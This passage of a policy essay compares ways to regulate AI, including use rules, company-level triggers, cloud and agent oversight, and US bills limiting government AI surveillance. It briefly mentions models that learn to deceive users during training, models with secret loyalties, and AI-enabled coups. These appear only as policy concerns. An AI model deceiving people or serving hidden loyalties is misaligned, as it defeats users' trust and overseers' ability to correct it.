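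Supporters of regulating uses reply that harm depends on what people do with a tool. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) says that the law punishes someone who hurts a person with a hammer but doesn't tell manufacturers how to make hammers. Perault writes for a16z, a venture capital firm with an interest in light rules for startups. He argues that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers to a complicated law on model development and a startup can't. He would rather governments enforce existing laws against fraud and discrimination, for instance by giving prosecutors technical training. Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), similarly warns that if the makers of general-purpose tools are liable for misuse, only big companies will be able to make them.

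Regulating uses protects people only where a rule covers the use, and existing laws sometimes provide one. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* gives the example of HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, which governs how AI tools handle patients' data although Congress wrote it long before those tools existed. HIPAA helps the patients in the earlier hospital example, but no comparable federal law protects the people whose location data the police buy from a broker.

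Rules on use can also cover far more activity than rules on models. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues this in *Ninety-five theses on AI*, citing the EU AI Act. He calls compute thresholds that pick out the leading labs "as light-touch and well-targeted as it gets", at least as a temporary measure. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends them as the best available way to reduce the burden of regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that a government that regulates use will have to check everyone's use of everything, and that the natural result is "universal surveillance".

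That is a real danger if the rule covers what private individuals may ask a chatbot, but much less so if it covers the police, because an inspector can check whether a police force is compiling files on protesters without watching anyone else.

Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the Carnegie paper, answered Hammond and Mowshowitz in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. He agreed that the EU's approach was too broad but wanted to regulate people's conduct, whatever tool they use. His example was the AI Act's ban on systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. When OpenAI presented GPT-4o in May 2024, a researcher turned on his phone's camera and asked the model to guess his mood. Ball saw no obvious reason to forbid ChatGPT to guess a pupil's mood when a teacher may lawfully do so. Hammond replied in the comments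 that conduct rules would be better than use rules but still broader than a threshold that applies to a few labs.

Ball's approach handles scale poorly. An officer may read one protester's public posts, so a rule that treats people and software alike would seem to let a model read everyone's. A legislature could avoid this by forbidding the police to compile files on peaceful protesters by any method. That would still be a conduct rule, and in one respect better than a ban on using AI, because it would also stop the police from having clerks compile the files.

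Rules based on use are harder to write for general-purpose models. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) observes that a predictive system has an intended task, which its builder can express in the training data. For example, a regulator can ask whether a system scores loan applications fairly. A developer that has to assess a chatbot's intended use has no such task to examine.

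### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a trigger that depends on who the developer is. They think a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers as companies, much as many financial rules apply to banks. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because manufacturers rarely do anything that makes a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's processes fail, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks.

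Their example of a model-based law is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and an amendment added the condition that this compute cost at least $100 million. Developers of these models would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

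The same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering. It beat many larger models at coding, but it almost certainly used too little training compute for the bill to cover it. Training compute is also hard to count. A regulator would have to decide, for example, whether to include the computation that produced artificial training data, or a training run that failed and had to restart. Companies near the threshold would have an incentive to favor the answer that kept them below it.

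A law could instead apply to models with a proven dangerous capability, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would then have a reason not to look for one. Companies' own frameworks create a milder version of this incentive, because a company that finds a dangerous capability has to add safeguards. Some dangers also come from combining models. A developer might have a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of pathogens and a weaker model that has such knowledge, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

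Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of use-based regulation is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until mid-March 2025. It covered any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to a job or to services such as banking and healthcare. Developers, distributors and business users would have had to write risk management plans and impact assessments. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that posting a job advert on social media might have counted, because an algorithm determines who sees it. Using a chatbot to draft the job description might have counted too.

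Their example is a small business, which they say the bill exempted as a user, but their point also applies to a company with 5,000 employees. It is a better argument against broad definitions than against use triggers, because a narrow use trigger, such as a law that forbids police to rank people by political opinion, would not require anyone to write an assessment of a job advert.

For the risks they care about most, Ball and Ramakrishnan have a stronger objection to rules about users' conduct. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users can't detect or correct that, and may be deceived themselves. A rule about their conduct would apply too late, after training, and to people who can't fix the problem.

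Ball and Ramakrishnan draft an example of a trigger that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. A company might try to avoid the trigger by splitting $1.2 billion of spending among three subsidiaries. They reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. They admit that if cheap models become dangerous too, they have no very good proposal for regulating them beyond strengthening society's defences, but they maintain that the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

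The trigger leaves open what a company would have to do. The paper describes a range of duties without endorsing any particular set:

- At the light end, a developer would tell the public or the government at regular intervals about major new capabilities, its safety tests and its precautions against sabotage by insiders.
- In between, it would have to adopt plans for managing new risks, and perhaps appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board or hire independent safety auditors.
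- At the heavy end, regulators would oversee it as closely as a nuclear power plant, with operating licences and continuous inspections.

With regular reports, nobody has to decide when an updated model counts as new, as they would under rules that apply when a developer releases a new model. California's SB 53 is a partial step in this direction because it combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold and regulates some of a developer's internal practices.

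Suppose a developer that spends $5 billion a year on AI research sells a model to the police data unit for $2 million. The developer is far above the Carnegie threshold, but none of the sample duties concerns its customers. It would have to report new capabilities, but matching phone records to names isn't a new capability. The paper also suggests making developers publish a specification of how their models should behave, but only for models available to the public, which would leave out a special version for government agencies.

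Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately limit their proposal to new risks from the most advanced systems and accept that harmful uses may need other laws. But their structure could easily include a duty that covers surveillance. A legislature could require covered developers to report each year how many government customers have exemptions from the standard usage policy, and which bans those exemptions remove. Unlike a model-based law, a company-based law could require this without linking it to a property of the model. Governments would presumably object to publishing the details of classified contracts, though a legislative committee could receive them in private.

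A research-spending threshold is harder to apply to the campaign tool. A consultancy with 40 employees might spend $3 million adapting a downloadable model to write to every voter in a state. That is 0.3% of the threshold, so the law wouldn't apply to it. If the consultancy bought access from OpenAI instead, the law would cover OpenAI but still not the consultancy. Research spending is a reasonable guide to who might build the next dangerous model, but it is almost no help in identifying who is sending messages to voters.

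### Systems, agents and clouds

Goemans and colleagues, who introduced the idea of asset gain, want several kinds of governance alongside rules for models. The table's entries for what each party could observe follow mostly from that party's place in the supply chain. The obstacles it lists are ones that Goemans and colleagues acknowledge.

| Layer | What it could observe | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|
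| Systems: companies that build products on a model | The product's purpose, its tools and often the customer | There are very many such companies, and it is hard to identify the ones that matter |
| Entities: the organisations that develop and deploy AI | Internal reviews, incentives and who approved a decision | Weak against open-weight models; licensing can favour established companies; compliance can become box-ticking |
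| Agents: AI systems that act with little supervision | Which agent took an action, and what access it had | Tests of a single model miss what happens when agents interact |
| Clouds: companies that rent out computing power | Customers' identities, computing patterns and possibly content | Privacy law, cost, coordination between providers and immature technology |

The system layer looks the most useful against surveillance. A developer may not know why a police force wants a general model, but a contractor that builds a tool for mapping protesters' contacts knows what the tool is for. However, Goemans and colleagues would focus on systems that make a model significantly more capable, especially in areas such as coding and cybersecurity. The contractor's tool might only connect the model to phone records.

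A legal commentary in Just Security on Elon Musk's chatbot Grok suggests a better test for such products. It argues that when trivial prompts reliably produce unlawful output, regulators should look at the feature that makes the harm repeatable, and not only at individual users. By that reasoning, a button that lists everyone who attended a march would matter more than the power of the model behind it. However, the test depends on the output being unlawful, and such a list may be lawful.

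Rules for agents could help investigators after the event. Goemans and colleagues suggest giving each agent a unique ID and limiting what it can access. If an agency had to log which files each agent opened and for which officer, an inspector could see that one officer's agent had opened 50,000 files in a night. The inspector would have to be independent and allowed to read the log.

Goemans and colleagues discuss three ways a cloud provider could monitor its customers. It could verify their identities, though critics have called earlier proposals for this incompatible with privacy rules. It could scan a targeted part of their activity and keep logs only when software detects, with high confidence, a particular kind of misuse, such as pathogen development. It could also look for unusual amounts of computing, which might reveal a large-scale search for software flaws.

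Computing patterns would reveal little about surveillance. In the earlier example, about 760 chips could process a million personal files in under four hours, and an insurer working through old claims would produce much the same pattern. Goemans and colleagues think the methods work best together. A suspicious classifier result and a jump in computing might justify inspecting the logs, unless the activity fits a verified customer's legitimate purposes. A police force is easy to verify and has legitimate reasons to read phone records, so the exception that protects honest researchers from inspection would tend to protect the police unit as well.

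Critics of the whole approach can argue that base models still determine most of what a system can do, and that spreading effort over several layers would create an expensive patchwork. Goemans and colleagues accept that some of their alternatives may not work, but argue that waiting to prepare them until rules for models had failed would be worse. This is a good case for research and trials, but a weaker one for making cloud companies inspect customers' data now, because current methods can't yet distinguish a surveillance programme from an insurance company.

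### Adding surveillance and power to the frameworks

A developer could also keep its capability thresholds and extend them to new harms. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar in Texas, makes part of the case for this in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*. He wants governments to concentrate on abilities that create new threats and leave "boring AI" to existing law. Bioweapons are his clearest case, but he also discusses software that infers depression from someone's language or pregnancy from their shopping. He calls such inference a "threshold breach" because it creates personal data that nobody agreed to share.

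Frazier then grants that reasonable people might see only a more intense version of an old problem, and he later lists privacy among the familiar concerns that existing frameworks can handle with modest changes. His uncertainty is understandable, since shops were already guessing which customers were pregnant before language models existed.

Unmasking anonymous writers may be a better candidate for a threshold. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) describes studies in which AI agents matched pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in interviews from which researchers had removed identifying details. Older software mostly needed a shared name or phone number to link two records, but a language model can use the substance and style of what someone wrote.

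A developer could test for this before release by giving the model 1,000 anonymous accounts whose owners have consented and counting how many owners it names correctly. The hospital scheduler doesn't need this ability, so restricting it would burden ordinary customers much less than a general threshold for surveillance would. Some customers, such as investigators tracing a blackmailer, have good reasons to want it, and developers could give them access separately. But the threshold wouldn't restrict a police unit whose records already include names, and a government might well be one of the customers given access.

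Other proposals concern the concentration of power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that AI could let a very small group seize a country, because leaders would need fewer soldiers and officials to cooperate. They want developers to write rules against AI-assisted coups into their models' specifications and the terms on which they supply governments, and to have auditors check models for secret loyalties.

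This is an extreme version of the earlier point that an agency using a model needs fewer people who might refuse. The weakness of such rules is that the people they are meant to restrain, company executives and heads of government, are also the people most able to change them. Davidson and colleagues therefore also recommend giving several institutions access to powerful systems and oversight of them. A company policy alone would be a weak defence against a government that can threaten the company, as the Pentagon threatened Anthropic.

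### Bills on government surveillance

Congress could restrict the agencies themselves. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began, several Democratic senators started writing limits on military AI. In March, Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported that Adam Schiff was drafting a bill and considering adding it to the annual defence bill.

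The Pentagon's chief technology officer has said that no further restriction is needed because law and department policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. In May the department announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Just Security replies that the Pentagon doesn't count data it buys from brokers as surveillance. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* adds that the government doesn't count foreign intelligence programmes that collect Americans' messages either, since they don't target Americans.

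During the Vietnam War, the US Army also used some 1,500 agents to watch civil rights and anti-war groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. At the prices in the earlier example, a model could read a file on each of them for about $11,000.

The **AI Guardrails Act**, which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March, would forbid the Defense Department to use AI for domestic mass surveillance. Her office (*AI Guardrails Act*, 2026) describes the provision as reinforcing existing protections, and according to Responsible Statecraft it covers only spying without a legal reason. If so, it has nearly the same gap as an "any lawful use" clause. It would still be harder to remove than Biden's 2024 framework, which a president could rescind with a signature.

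Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's **Secure and Accountable Military AI Act** goes much further. It would prohibit the department from using AI for "person-based analysis or tracking" of US persons in the United States, with narrow exceptions for cybersecurity and force protection, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026). Because the rule covers the analysis, it would apply however the department got the data.

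The trigger for analysis of a person may be too broad, since it would cover checking an applicant for a security clearance or investigating an officer suspected of spying for China. An exception for people who have consented or are under individual suspicion would exclude both cases. The existing exception for force protection may be too generous, since a commander could use it to justify monitoring anyone who plans to protest outside a base.

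MeriTalk describes another June bill that would extend its limits to the Pentagon's support for other agencies. Otherwise, the military could do the analysis and give the results to an agency that the military bills don't cover, such as an immigration agency.

Slotkin expected the defence bill to include her text, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. The Senate Armed Services Committee instead largely followed a proposal by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed when it approved its version on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, finds that this text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals, and that the House committee's version is more deferential to the Pentagon. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's bill was still the committee's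 text, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

Other bills would restrict the data. *Mapping AI Policy* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026) lists data suppliers, chip makers, cloud providers and developers as parties that regulation could target. For surveillance, restricting data may be the most practical place to start, because an agency can replace a model much more easily than a year's records of people's movements.

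The **Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act** would stop federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House passed it in 2024 with bipartisan support, but the Senate never took it up. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a similar bill, is still pending. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also wants Congress to close the loophole that allows these purchases.

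The loophole has become more valuable to agencies since June 2026, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* extended *Carpenter* to location data covering even short periods.

Agencies can fairly ask why they shouldn't buy data that any advertiser can buy. The best answer is that agencies, unlike advertisers, can arrest people. A ban on government purchases would also leave the data on sale to foreign spies, which is an argument for restricting the brokers too.

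In October, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley proposed the Ban Flock Act, named after a company that makes number-plate cameras. Rowe (2026) reports in *AOC, Sanders, Merkley roll out bill to ban Flock cameras* that the act would bar federal agencies from using or accessing data from automated plate readers.

The bills would apply quite differently if a Pentagon unit bought a year of phone location data for a city and used a model to identify who attended protests there.

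| Bill | Would it stop the unit? |
|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act | Probably not, if the department's lawyers find a legal reason |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act | Probably, by stopping the purchase |
| Ban Flock Act | No, because the data comes from phones |

If an immigration agency did the same thing, only the ban on buying the data would be likely to stop it. None of the four bills, as their sponsors and the press describe them, would cover a city police department, although the department might lose some help from federal agencies.

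These proposals' prospects are uncertain. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. If the president vetoed a bill limiting his agencies, even the new Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.
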